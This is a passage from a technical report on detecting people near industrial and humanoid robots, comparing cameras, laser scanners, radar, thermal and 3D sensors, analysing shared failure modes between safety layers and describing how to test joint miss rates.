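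| Climbing in above the plane | Usually in view | May miss the person | Depends on its height and position | Unlikely |
| Faulty vision model | May miss the worker | Uses no such model | Uses no such model | No, unless the model controls muting |
| Running towards the robot | May stop the robot too late | May stop the robot too late | May stop the robot too late | Yes |
| Worn brakes or a shared stop circuit | Robot may not stop in time | Robot may not stop in time | Robot may not stop in time | Yes |

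Darkness, crouching and vision-model errors account for much of the camera's weakness but hardly affect laser scanners or light curtains. This is the main reason to add a scanner or curtain. Situations that are hard for a camera are often easy for these sensors, and methods that differ in this way can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

The argument that the two layers share failures rests on physical principles and tests of individual devices. No published study appears to have counted how many people a camera-based layer and a safety scanner both missed in the same robot cell. The overlaps in the table arise from ordinary conditions, such as bins that stand in the same place for years and brakes that wear out, so a designer should not multiply the two devices' failure rates as if they were independent.

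### What the extra sensor costs

Along a 3 m open side, the curtain needs about 2.3 m² of floor space between itself and the danger, and the scanner needs about 5.7 m². The example cell's bin is well inside either boundary, so the robot would stop every time the worker refilled it.

The designer can recover some of that lost time by switching between protective fields. For instance, the scanner could monitor a smaller area near the bin while the robot works at the far end of the bench. SICK warns that somebody may already be standing in a new field when it becomes active, so the scanner has to switch early enough to detect them and stop the robot before the arm returns.

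Moving the bin outside the boundary would be simpler still. A sliding tray or short conveyor could carry the parts in, and the worker would rarely need to approach the arm. But the worker and the robot would then no longer work side by side. If the job requires them to, the scanner will stop the robot for most of the time they work together.

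## Radar, thermal and 3D safety sensors where a scan plane is not enough

The scanner in the example cell guards a robot that stays on its bench. A mobile manipulator (an arm on a wheeled base) or a humanoid that walks between workstations carries its sensors with it and works well above the height of a scan plane, so it needs other ways to detect people.

### Robots that reach, move and fall

A scanner on a mobile base covers a thin slice near the floor, while the arm works at chest height and can extend past the base. The scanner field calculated earlier was 1.9 m deep, measured from the edge of the robot's reach. If the gripper reaches 0.9 m beyond the edge of the base, the field must extend 2.8 m from the base, plus the base's braking distance. In an aisle 3 m wide, the robot would stop for the shelves on both sides.

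Each rack a mobile robot passes also creates a new blind area. A worker who steps out from behind a rack 0.6 m from the robot's path reaches that path in 0.375 s, but the example robot needs 0.4 s to stop. Any sensor on the robot that needs a clear line of sight will detect this worker too late, so the robot has to slow down before the corner or get its warning from another source.

Stopping can be dangerous for a two-legged robot, because it falls if it loses power while standing. Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes an early safety set-up in which the company's humanoid, Digit, fell if it lost contact with an external safety controller. Agility later put a safety controller on board and added a category 1 stop, which brings the robot to a controlled halt before cutting the power.

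A robot 1.75 m tall can hit anyone within about 1.75 m when it topples, an area of nearly 10 m². Sitting down avoids the fall but takes time. If it took 2 s, a worker walking towards the robot would cover 3.2 m, so the robot would have to start sitting when the worker was about 5 m away. A false stop can therefore create a new hazard with a legged robot, whereas a bench arm only loses some output. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) describes legged humanoids as less predictable and riskier near people than similar robots on wheels.

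### What each sensor shares with a colour camera

The table shows whether each of the three causes of missed people can also affect the alternative sensors. The ratings are for individual commercial products, not the technology in general.

| Sensor | What it measures | Occlusion | Darkness | Unusual pose | Example rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar | Radio echoes from the body | Shared behind metal, less so behind cardboard | Not shared | Not shared if any movement triggers a stop | PL d |
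| Thermal camera | Infrared given off by a warm body | Shared | Not shared | Shared if the software looks for a human shape | None found |
| 3D safety camera | Distance to the surface at each pixel | Shared | Depends on whether it supplies its own light | Not shared if any object triggers a stop | PL c or PL d |
| Touch or proximity skin | Pressure, or a body close to the surface | Not shared | Not shared | Not shared | PL e |

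Radar calculates distance from the echo of a radio wave, and speed from the change in the echo's frequency. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) describes radar as largely immune to poor lighting and resilient in bad weather. Its typical problems are interference from other radars and multipath reflections, in which a wave bounces off another surface and creates a ghost target. Around steel machinery, ghosts could cause many false stops. A motionless person is harder to separate from the background than a walking one, so radars built for safety detect very small movements, such as breathing. Inxpect sells radars of this kind with a PL d rating.

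A 3D safety camera can monitor a volume around the arm, including the space above a scan plane, and stop the robot when any surface appears there. SICK's safeVisionary2, a time-of-flight camera, is rated PL c, so it could not support a PL d safety function by itself. Pilz's older SafetyEYE, which uses several ceiling-mounted cameras, reached PL d. Neither system can measure what is behind a stack of crates.

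Skins don't need a view of the worker. Some sense pressure, like Airskin, a padded cover with a PL e rating, and others sense a nearby body before contact. But they react late. With the braking figures used earlier, the example arm travels 0.25 m before it stops from 1 m/s. A skin that senses a stationary person 0.1 m away could prevent contact only if the arm moved no faster than about 0.55 m/s. A skin also protects only the parts it covers, which often exclude the tool and the payload, and it does not stop a humanoid from falling on somebody.

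### The 2024 thermal sensor test

A thermal camera works in complete darkness, but crates and ordinary window glass block the infrared radiation from a body. Clothing at 28 °C stands out against a floor at 20 °C but almost disappears in a workshop that is also at 28 °C.

*A Cost-Effective Thermal Imaging Safety Sensor for Industry 5.0 and Collaborative Robotics* (Barros, Fraga-Lamas and colleagues, 2024) describes a prototype built for about €200. Its camera records only 160 × 120 pixels, and its software uses two simple tests instead of a neural network. The movement test compares successive frames and triggers if at least 5% of the pixels change. The region test divides the frame into quarters and triggers if the average value in any quarter is at least 20% above the whole-frame average. The sensor reports a detection if either test triggers.

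The team ran the software on 1,114 frames recorded in a research laboratory.

| | Software reports a person | Software reports nobody |
|---|---|---|
| **Person present (1,057 frames)** | 1,040 | 17 |
| **Nobody present (57 frames)** | 16 | 41 |

The overall accuracy was 97.0%, but a program that always answered "person" would have scored 94.9% because so few frames were empty. The miss rate of 1.6% and the false-alarm rate of 28% on empty frames are more informative.

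The counts also do not fit the published rule, which says that either test is enough for a detection. Under that rule, the combined system must raise at least the 44 false alarms that the movement test raised by itself, but it raised only 16. Either the software combined the tests in some other way or the counts contain an error, so the 1.6% may not apply to the design as described.

Pose and position could matter too, although Barros and colleagues do not break down the results by either. At 5 m, a standing person fills at most about 760 pixels in this camera's image, fewer than the 960 that the movement test requires. The region test works poorly when a person is in the middle of the frame, because their heat is spread over all four quarters. The frames came from one room on four days, in bursts of four per second, so many were probably almost identical.

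Doubt about poses remains in newer work. In the 2026 tests on TriSAR-3D, adding a thermal camera did not help detectors find people lying down when the training data contained no people in that pose.

### Fixed cameras that look round obstacles

Radar, lidar and a thermal camera on a humanoid's chest use three physical principles but have almost the same viewpoint. A cheap camera on a wall can detect the worker behind the rack when none of them can. Detecting the worker 3 m before the corner gives the robot 1.9 s of warning. NVIDIA's *Robot Safety* argues for what the company calls outside-in safety, in which cameras around the building cover areas that walls, loads and vehicles hide from the robot, and the argument is sound for occlusion.

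In NVIDIA's reference design, the information passes through four stages:

1. Perception software finds and tracks people and vehicles. It reports when someone enters a marked zone, crosses a virtual tripwire or comes too close to a vehicle.
2. A camera monitor checks the image quality of the same video streams.
3. An event integrator combines reports from several cameras and discards any that arrive too late.
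4. A decision program, on a separate part of the processor, can slow or stop the robot, or mute the robot's own safety sensors.

NVIDIA's *Deploy AI Perception* explains that tripwires can count people in and out of an area the cameras cannot fully cover. The count lets the system keep track of people who are not visible in the current frame. But if the software misses a worker crossing the line into a trailer, the count stays wrong for as long as they are inside.

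Cameras with different viewpoints still share the gaps of one neural object detector, RT-DETR, which is the main source of safety information according to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*. The deployment guide also recommends using the same camera model and settings throughout. This makes delays more predictable and results easier to combine, but it gives all the cameras the same weakness in, for example, low light.

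According to NVIDIA's *Safety AI Monitor (SAIM)*, the camera monitor learns each camera's normal brightness, sharpness and colour during installation. It also sensibly treats every camera as untrusted at start-up until that camera has delivered a run of healthy frames. However, NVIDIA tells users in *Known Limitations* to run the system without the monitor if the processor it needs is unavailable.

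A newer check on the perception software can fail in a more worrying way. If it reports that the software's output is invalid, the decision program logs new events but does not act on them. NVIDIA warns that this suppresses decisions without putting the robot into a safe state, that the behaviour has not been validated for safety use, and that the check is optional. In the trailer-loading arrangement described earlier, a worker might enter while the forklift's own sensors are muted, and the decision program could log the event that should restore those sensors without acting on it.

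### What TÜV Rheinland inspected

NVIDIA describes the trailer-loading example as "a safety concept inspected by TÜV Rheinland", a German testing company. A safety concept sets out the hazards and how a design is supposed to control them. Inspecting one is useful, but it does not certify a finished forklift with its cameras and software. The announcement also gives no figure for how often the detector misses people.

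The company's product page refers more loosely to "solutions developed, tested, and inspected by TÜV Rheinland". The current software is an early-access release, and NVIDIA says customers should not use some of its features in production. NVIDIA has also validated the trailer-loading application for only one forklift. With two in the area, the software may not reliably match a safety command to the right vehicle.

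### Whether the same cameras feed the learned layer

NVIDIA's warehouse software can send the same camera streams to a vision-language model called Cosmos3 Nano Reasoner, although the quick-start settings leave it off. NVIDIA's *Alerting Service* describes two ways to use the model. Both send alerts to staff and do not control the forklift.

In verification mode, the tracker reports when a pedestrian and a forklift come close, and the model examines a video clip to confirm or reject the report. The model never receives clips of pedestrians the tracker missed, so it can reduce false alarms but not misses.

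The model also rejects an alert when visibility is too poor to assess the scene. That may be reasonable for keeping an alert feed readable, but a robot controlled by the same rule would keep moving when it was too dark to assess the scene.

In real-time mode, the model processes every camera's stream without waiting for the tracker, so it could in principle find people the tracker missed. But the rules supplied with the software cover problems such as missing protective equipment, damaged loads and blocked pathways, not a person near a robot. The model receives clips of 5 to 8 seconds at one frame per second, and a worker can walk 12.8 m during an 8-second clip. The blocked-pathway rule could still help prevent accidents by alerting staff to stray crates before anyone kneels behind them.

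### What humanoid makers have disclosed

Agility unveiled Digit 5 in September 2026. Earlier versions worked behind barriers, but the company designed this one to share space with people. According to Claims Journal, the robot uses new sensors and AI algorithms to detect people nearby, and it can stop or sit down to avoid a collision. It also gives visual and audible signals before it moves.

The human detection runs on NVIDIA's IGX Thor, a computer inside the robot, as Agility Robotics announced before the launch. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* that the data comes from "a host of vision-based sensors". In McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker*, Agility's chief executive says that a robot coming down an aisle must first distinguish a person from a stone pillar.

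A recognition step makes sense because the robot cannot sit down every time it passes a pillar. However, this step can miss people for all three reasons, and a worker lying on the floor is a particular concern. Agility may have a separate response to unrecognised obstacles, but these accounts do not describe one. They also give no miss rate, either overall or for people who are hidden, badly lit or in unusual poses.

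The Performance Level in Agility's publicity, PL d, applies to the safety controller, not the human detector. Heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* reports that rating for the controller in an earlier version, and the company's release on Business Wire applies it to the same component.

Agility is also using an NVIDIA inspection laboratory to examine Digit's software and AI components before an outside body decides on certification. The laboratory is accredited, but NVIDIA also sells the computer and software that run the detection, so the outside assessment matters more. Agility says it wants measurable AI performance, known causes of failure and monitoring after deployment. Those are the right aims, and publishing the measurements would let customers judge whether Agility meets them.

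Some other makers are adding different sensors. *Der tote Winkel der Humanoiden* (Stockhausen, 2026) describes a humanoid with a Waveye imaging radar in its chest at a research factory in Stuttgart. The Robot Report lists proximity sensors and a rear-view camera on Agile Robots' humanoid, Agile ONE. Radar should help in the dark, and a rear camera covers an area the front cameras cannot. It is unclear from either description whether these sensors can stop the robot by themselves or only supply data to a shared network, where one recognition failure could cancel their benefit.

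### What still links different sensors

Even sensors that work on different physical principles usually share a mounting, a clock and some software. Possenti and colleagues sort the faults of cameras, lidar and radar in vehicles into five categories: hardware, environmental, calibration, software and synergistic (faults that combine). The categories apply across sensor types, so they are a useful guide to shared causes in robots.

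Sensors mounted on the same structure can lose calibration together. If a collision tilts a bracket carrying both a camera and a radar by 2 degrees, both place a worker 5 m away about 17 cm from the true position. The two readings still agree, so comparing them does not reveal the error. Heat could have a similar effect, since studies cited by Possenti and colleagues found that temperature shifts the calibration of both lidar and radar.

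Timing differences between sensors cause larger position errors when the robot moves. If a humanoid turns at 90 degrees per second and its radar data is 0.1 s older than its camera data, the two sensors place a worker 3 m away at two points 47 cm apart. Software that accepts only matching detections might then discard both. NVIDIA's event integrator drops reports with old timestamps, so an error in a shared clock could make it drop fresh reports from every camera at once.

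Combining sensors that rely on different physics reduces shared failures most when the cause is weather. Fog scatters both visible light and a lidar's laser pulses, but it affects radar much less. Water and dust on a radar's cover also weaken its signal, so a wet, dirty loading bay could degrade cameras, lidar and radar together, though not equally. These combined faults are the least studied. Earlier test tools mostly introduced faults into one type of sensor, or at most into cameras and lidar together.

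Software that merges several sensors can also hide the loss of one. Possenti and colleagues point out that such systems often keep working when a sensor degrades but do not identify which sensor is at fault. If a humanoid's radar stops contributing but its cameras still find everyone in good light, the robot is as vulnerable to a lighting failure as one with no radar, and nobody may notice until the lights fail.

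The team also released software with 94 ways to corrupt recorded sensor data (41 for cameras, 27 for lidar and 26 for radar), each at four levels of severity. Their paper shows what the corrupted data looks like but does not report how many people detectors miss in it. The taxonomy covers only faults in the sensors and their built-in processing, so it leaves out the gaps in training data that different sensors can share.

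## Designing and testing layers against shared misses

In the example cell, the judge and the monitor both depend on the same overhead camera. A designer could keep that camera and make its misses much less dangerous with four changes.

| Change | What it removes | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Add a laser scanner with its own path to the stop circuit | Misses caused by darkness, crouching or faulty camera software, if the worker's legs are in the scan plane | A stop for every trip to the bin and every object left in the protective field |
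| Let the camera layers lower the speed limit but never raise it | Cases where a camera miss cancels another sensor's detection | The false stops of all the layers add up |
| Treat unknown or stale results as "person present" | Misses caused by frozen frames, missing depth values and crashed programs | A slowdown or stop at each interruption |
| Raise an alarm when the layers disagree | Weaknesses in one layer that another layer hides | Time spent on checks, and extra stops if the alarm halts the robot |

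Even with all four changes, the robot could still hit a worker who lies below the scan plane in a pose that neither camera layer recognises.

### A separate path to the stop circuit

The scanner's two safety outputs run on their own cables to the robot's safety controller. The camera's computer and network are not part of that path, so a crashed program or a broken link cannot block the scanner's stop. Both systems still use the same brakes, so the designer has to measure the stopping time regularly.

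The bin is the main source of lost time. If the worker refills it six times an hour and each visit stops the robot for 20 seconds, the cell loses two minutes an hour. Moving the bin outside the protective field avoids most of these stops and removes the shadow it casts across the field.

### Cameras that can only add caution

With the scanner in place, the safety controller limits the robot to the lowest speed that any layer allows:

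v = min(v_scanner, v_monitor, v_judge)

If both camera layers miss the worker, the limit is v_scanner, the same as in a cell without a camera. The camera software must not be able to mute the scanner or shrink its field.

False stops add up under this rule. If the scanner, monitor and judge falsely stop the robot for 1%, 2% and 5% of its running time, the total can reach 8%. Kim and colleagues describe the same problem and suggest that a judge should often trigger a wider clearance instead of a stop. In their example, a child walks towards the path of a robot carrying a hot pan. A fixed rule would freeze the robot with the pan in its gripper. In their design, the control layer widens the clearance from 0.3 m to 1 m, slows the robot and takes another route. They have not tested this, and the clearance still depends on something detecting the child.

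A camera can also help engineers design a protective field without influencing the running robot. In the system by Bajrami and colleagues, a camera recorded where people walked during several production shifts. Software replayed those paths against each possible protective field and counted the stops it would have caused. The software weighed the stops against speed, because a smaller field forces the robot to move more slowly unless it can brake harder. A safety engineer then reviewed the proposed field, which had to pass the normal acceptance procedure before use.

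The proposed field was about 17% smaller in one cell, and productivity rose by an average of 9% across two cells. The companies' data is confidential, so outsiders cannot check the gain.

Bajrami and colleagues argue that a camera error can make the recommendation worse but cannot weaken the installed protection. This is largely right. If the camera misses everyone who kneels, the software underestimates how many stops a field will cause, but the field must still be large enough to protect someone approaching at 1.6 m/s. The argument depends on the engineer using the correct stopping time to check the field's size.

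The two companies agreed to the installation only because the camera could not affect safety. That restriction also prevents the camera from helping a worker whom the scanner misses. For the example cell, it is better to let the camera layers add caution, provided the workers can tolerate the extra stops.

### Treating unknown and stale results as a person

Each camera layer needs to be able to report "person", "clear" or "unknown". "Unknown" covers missing depth values, unreadable replies, failed health checks and results that are too old. The controller responds to "unknown" as it would to a person. AEGIS did the reverse when it counted an unreadable reply as zero hands. The Fraunhofer IPA rule takes the safer approach to one fault, stopping the robot when its camera disconnects.

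Bermuth, Poeppel and Reif's *KoARob* describes a camera system from the University of Augsburg that includes such a rule. A robot arm lifts returned parcels onto a table, where a worker inspects them. The software divides the space into 5 cm cubes and stops the robot if the cubes around the worker overlap those the robot occupies. It also stops the robot if either set of cubes is out of date, and lets it move again only after 100 milliseconds of clear results.

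The age limit has to count from when the camera captured the image, and the protective distance has to allow for that delay. Accepting results 0.2 s older than the original calculation assumed would add 0.52 m to the example cell's protective distance of 1.21 m. A vision-language judge that takes two seconds per answer cannot meet such a limit, so it needs a separate, longer one. When its answer expires, the robot could slow down instead of stopping.

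A limit that is too strict would make the cell unusable. If a camera running at 30 frames per second randomly loses one frame in 1,000, stopping the robot for every lost frame causes about 108 stops an hour. Tolerating two lost frames in a row almost eliminates these stops but adds about 17 cm to the protective distance. Real dropouts often come in bursts, so the designer should measure them before choosing the limit.

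### Camera health checks

*Clean-Reference Streaming Detection of Lens Occlusion and Photometric Transitions* (Ma, Yan and Wu, 2026) describes a simple check for covered lenses and sudden changes in the scene. It compares the brightness and fine detail of each frame with the average of recent normal frames. In the paper's main test, the check reported a covered lens if detail fell below 45% of normal and brightness changed by a moderate amount. Frames that trigger an alarm never enter the average, so the check does not start treating a covered lens as normal.

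The check raised no false alarms in about nine hours of video. On real footage from two cameras, it found 66.7% of covered frames within its design limits but only 1.6% of those outside them. Those limits exclude partial covers, blur and moved cameras. Dust that builds up over weeks would probably become part of the average. The check is also meant to ignore changes in room lighting, which suits a surveillance camera but could let the robot in the cell keep running after somebody switches off the lights. The designer should therefore add a fixed minimum brightness.

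A different approach scores how well the camera can support detection. Aher (2026), in *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis*, trained a network to estimate the severity s of twelve problems in a driving image, each from 0 to 1. The health score is

H = (1 − s₁)^w₁ × (1 − s₂)^w₂ × … × (1 − s₁₂)^w₁₂

where each w is a risk weight. Because the terms multiply, one serious problem can pull the whole score down. A blocked lens has a weight of 1.84, so a severity of 0.3 gives a score of 0.52, which Aher classes as critical. Low light has a weight of 1.30, and the same severity gives 0.63, which counts only as degraded.

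Seven kinds of artificial image degradation made a YOLOv8 detector fail, and for each one the score fell below 0.8 before the detector failed. On average, it did so 0.47 earlier on the severity scale. This is useful when fog gathers or daylight fades, but the score may give no warning when a lamp fails suddenly.

Neither check covers everything the cell needs. Detecting a frozen frame requires the capture-time check described earlier. The safety controller could also blink a small lamp in a corner of the camera's view, using a changing pattern that the software watches for. A knocked camera is harder to detect because, as Possenti and colleagues point out, each sensor can appear healthy after its calibration has shifted. Ma and colleagues' check reacted to only 3 of 80 sequences in which the view had moved. Painted marks on the floor would let the software test whether the camera still points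 where it should.

An image with no faults can pass all these checks and still not show a person who is there, such as a worker behind crates. Aher also notes that a small fault can hide a pedestrian while barely changing the statistics of the whole image.

### A warning signal from inside a robot model

Another approach is to look for signs of trouble inside the model that controls the robot. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) tested this in simulation with OpenVLA, a model that turns images and instructions into robot movements. Covering part of the image with a black rectangle cut successful episodes from 57 to 17 out of 100. Mahato and Ren then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to recognise from the model's internal signals when a failure was close.

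On failed episodes with the rectangle, the probe separated steps near the failure from other steps with an AUROC of 0.972, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the camera image shifted instead, the AUROC fell to 0.689. More importantly for a working cell, the best probe averaged 3.32 warnings per episode with an undisturbed image. If each warning stopped the robot, a cell that did the task 60 times an hour would stop about 200 times an hour.

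Some of those warnings may have been justified, since the model also failed 43 of 100 clean episodes in the main test. But new episodes could produce more warnings, because Mahato and Ren set the warning threshold on the same clean runs they used to count the warnings, and the probe's training and test episodes started from the same positions. The probe predicts failures such as dropping an object, rather than failures to detect a person, so it cannot replace a person detector.

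### Alarms when the layers disagree

If the scanner detects a leg in the middle of the camera's view and the monitor reports an empty floor, the robot still stops. A disagreement alarm also records that the monitor missed somebody. Without that record, the monitor could fail for months unnoticed because the scanner would keep stopping the robot.

Jamie Bell's thesis, *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination*, proposes alarms of this kind for a large orchard vehicle. One lidar method detects the reflective strips on high-visibility vests. If another channel detects a person within 4 m but the lidar method detects no vest there, the person may not be wearing one, and the vehicle could stop. If a single-camera method detects someone in the vehicle's path and the stereo cameras do not, the stereo pair may have a fault. Bell had noticed leaves, glare and water on the lenses in the orchards.

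The Augsburg project measured the drawbacks such alarms can have. Five stereo cameras filmed the worker, and three neural networks with different designs estimated the position of each body joint. Bermuth and colleagues compared two ways of combining the networks on 1,100 labelled images of ten people.

| Method | Cost | Margin needed to cover every joint |
|---|---|---|
| Stop if the three networks disagree about the number or position of people | The robot stops in 21% of images | 0.45 m |
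| Treat every position that any network reports as occupied | About 12% of reported joints are more than 0.5 m from the real ones | 0.30 m |

The second method usually suits a robot cell better. It lets the robot keep working when the networks disagree about something far away, and it still protects a worker whom only one network finds. The first method's stops would also cluster in places the cameras cover poorly, so a worker standing in such a place could keep the robot idle for as long as they stayed there.

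In the example cell, the alarm could just save the images and notify a supervisor, because the lowest-speed rule has already slowed or stopped the robot. The software should compare the layers only where both could have detected the worker. Otherwise, the alarm would go off every time a worker reached the edge of the camera's view.

The alarm cannot detect a miss that all the networks share. The Augsburg networks use the same five cameras, so they would all miss a worker hidden from all five, and their outputs would still agree.

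### Choosing methods that fail differently

Bell applied the principle of diversity when choosing software for the orchard vehicle. The candidates included two neural networks, one that marked people in lidar data and another that marked them in stereo camera images. Bell recommended leaving out the lidar network because its algorithm was similar to the stereo network's, even though the sensors were different. Bell instead kept a lidar method that grouped neighbouring points at similar distances and then classified each group.

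This was a sound decision even if the rejected network was more accurate. Suppose one lidar method misses 2% of people overall but half of the people the stereo cameras miss. A second method misses 5% overall but only 10% of the people the cameras miss. With the second method, a fifth as many people would be missed by both the lidar and the cameras.

Bell judged similarity from the designs and did not measure it. The replacement also ends in a neural network, so the two methods could still have trouble with the same poses. The vest detector is more clearly different because it relies on reflected laser light and a fixed threshold. In Bell's tests, it found every vest-wearer within 4 m, and the vehicle could stop in 1.4 m. It gave no false detections in more than 20,000 orchard frames, but it cannot find someone who has no vest or whose vest strips are hidden.

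Kim and colleagues recommend using a judge model that shares no parameters or training process with the model it checks, and has as little training data in common with it as possible. They also suggest adding sensors for cross-checking. They acknowledge that even models from different companies may share training data, and call for ways to measure the risk of shared failures.

### PROTECT and the nine-frame calculation

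Fraunhofer IKS's *PROTECT* is a project to make camera-based detection reliable enough for a robot cell. The arm runs at full speed, slows, or stops depending on which of three zones a person is in. The software has to distinguish people from the automated vehicles that share the floor, because the arm should not slow down for vehicles.

*Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments* (Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which three ceiling cameras cover the area from different angles to reduce occlusion. A neural network looks for people, and a conventional program looks for movement in case the network misses someone.

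The team tested detection on 2,520 frames that deliberately included difficult cases. The detector missed 1,897 of the 7,532 labelled people in these frames, or 25.2%. The target was fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, the limit for PL b. The team calculated that combining nine frames would meet this target, because 0.252⁹ is about 0.000004.

As Kurzidem and colleagues state, this works only if misses in different frames are independent. That condition fails in two of their examples, in which one person bends down to tie a shoe and another carries a box that hides most of their body. At 30 frames per second, nine frames cover less than a third of a second, so either person would be in nearly the same pose in all nine.

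The calculation also compares a probability per nine-frame check with a limit per hour. Even if the misses were independent, ten approaches an hour, each with one check, would give about four failures in 100,000 hours, four times the limit.

The movement detector is the better part of the design, because a person tying a shoe still moves. It would be less useful for detecting an unconscious worker. It also uses the same cameras, so both programs miss a person if crates block all three views. The paper does not report how many of the 1,897 missed people the movement detector found, which would show how much it adds.

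Fraunhofer IKS presents the system as an improvement on light barriers but says the safety of AI components is still an open issue. The published miss rate does not justify replacing a light barrier with this system, though it could justify using the cameras to add caution.

The Augsburg system found every person in its 1,100 images, but its three networks feed a single channel, and a single program checks the distance. Bermuth and colleagues therefore place it in Category B, the most basic structure in ISO 13849-1. They estimate that its self-tests catch less than 60% of dangerous faults, and say that certification would require much longer trials.

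### How many approaches a test needs

The most direct test is to count how often both layers miss the same worker. If the true rate of joint misses is p per approach, the chance of none in n approaches is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. An engineer who sees no joint misses in n approaches can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n.

Showing that the joint-miss rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 approaches without a joint miss. At 12 approaches an hour, that is 2,500 hours, or about 15 months of single shifts. One joint miss raises the requirement to about 47,000 approaches.

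The same rule applies to other tests that recorded no errors. Zero misses in the 1,100 Augsburg images would still be consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 0.27% per image, and the real uncertainty is larger because many images came from the same short sequences. Ma and colleagues recorded no false alarms in nine hours, which is consistent with a true rate of one every three hours.

The test also needs an independent record of who was in the cell. Ma and colleagues require the same for camera tests, because the absence of an alarm does not prove that nothing happened. To create this record, workers could wear radio tags, or people could review video from another camera.

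Testing each layer separately and multiplying the miss rates takes far fewer approaches than testing them together. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) describes this saving for automated vehicles, on the condition that engineers either show that the channels are independent or include the dependence in their calculation. One way to include it is a beta-binomial model, in which the chance of an error varies from one situation to another, as difficulty does in Eckhardt and Lee's model.

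Such models need a value for the dependence between layers, which *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) points out is hard to estimate from rare failures. Gottschalk and colleagues show that proving independence also takes a lot of data. If two layers each miss 1 approach in 100, the correlation between their misses must be about 0.01 or less for the joint miss rate to get near 1 in 10,000. By Gottschalk and colleagues' formula, demonstrating a correlation that low takes roughly 27,000 to 38,000 approaches, depending on the exact form of the test.

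### Running the judge on the monitor's misses

A cheaper test collects the monitor's misses and runs the judge on those images. Suppose the monitor misses 1 approach in 1,000 and the judge misses 1 in 100. Multiplying the rates predicts one joint miss in 100,000 approaches. If the judge also misses 80% of the workers whom the monitor missed, the real rate is

1/1,000 × 0.8 = 1/1,250

which is 80 times worse.

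This test exposes a bad pair quickly. If the judge misses 8 of the first 10 workers whom the monitor missed, an engineer can be 95% confident that the judge misses at least about half of such workers. The joint miss rate is then at least about 1 in 2,000.

Approving a good pair takes much longer. Showing a joint rate below 1 in 10,000 would require the judge to detect all of about 30 workers whom the monitor missed. If the monitor misses 1 worker per 1,000 approaches, collecting those 30 misses takes about 30,000 approaches, the same as the direct test. But the engineer can collect these misses during normal production and reuse the images for every new judge.

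The disagreement alarm supplies many of these images, because it records workers whom the scanner detected and the monitor missed. But it leaves out workers whom the scanner also missed, such as people lying down. The engineer has to add those cases separately, or the judge may appear more useful than it is.

Developers often already have the data to count the misses that two detectors share. Bell tested two versions of the lidar network on nearly the same set of about 720 people. One missed 77 and the other 126, and Bell shows cases where one version found a person the other missed. But the thesis does not include the number of people both versions missed, which could be anywhere from 0 to 77.

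### Staged trials and injected faults

Difficult cases are rare in normal work, so the engineer should also stage them. One plan combines three levels of occlusion, three levels of light and three poses, and runs each of the 27 combinations 20 times, for 540 trials in total. The robot's motors should be off while people take part, and mannequins can stand in for fallen workers. The trials should also include unusual clothing, because Kurzidem and colleagues found that protective suits can make people hard to recognise.

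For each combination, the engineer records the four counts described earlier (both layers, only the monitor, only the judge, neither) and weights the results by how often each situation occurs. If a worker is kneeling behind a crate on 1 approach in 200, and both layers miss the worker in the same 40 of 50 staged cases, that situation alone causes about one joint miss in 250 approaches.

Staged trials test whether the layers detect people. Fault injection, in which the engineer deliberately causes faults, tests whether the cell responds safely when part of it breaks.

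| Injected fault | Required response |
|---|---|
| Repeat an old image of the empty cell while a mannequin enters | The camera layers report "unknown" within the age limit |
| Cover half the lens | The health check fails and the robot slows or stops |
| Switch off the lights | The minimum-brightness check fails |
| Tilt the camera by 2 degrees | The floor-mark check fails |
| Close the judge program | The robot slows when the last answer expires |
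| Disconnect the camera's network cable | The scanner can still stop the robot |

The engineer should repeat these tests with different scenes and measure the response times. Software such as Possenti and colleagues' fault-injection toolkit can add many more faults to recorded data. Tests on recordings cannot check whether the stop command reaches the brakes, so the engineer also has to run some tests on the real robot, with nobody in reach.

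A new detector, judge or cell layout can change which workers both layers miss. The engineer can rerun the saved images in a few minutes after a software update, but has to repeat the affected trials after somebody moves the bin or the camera, because the old images no longer represent the cell.
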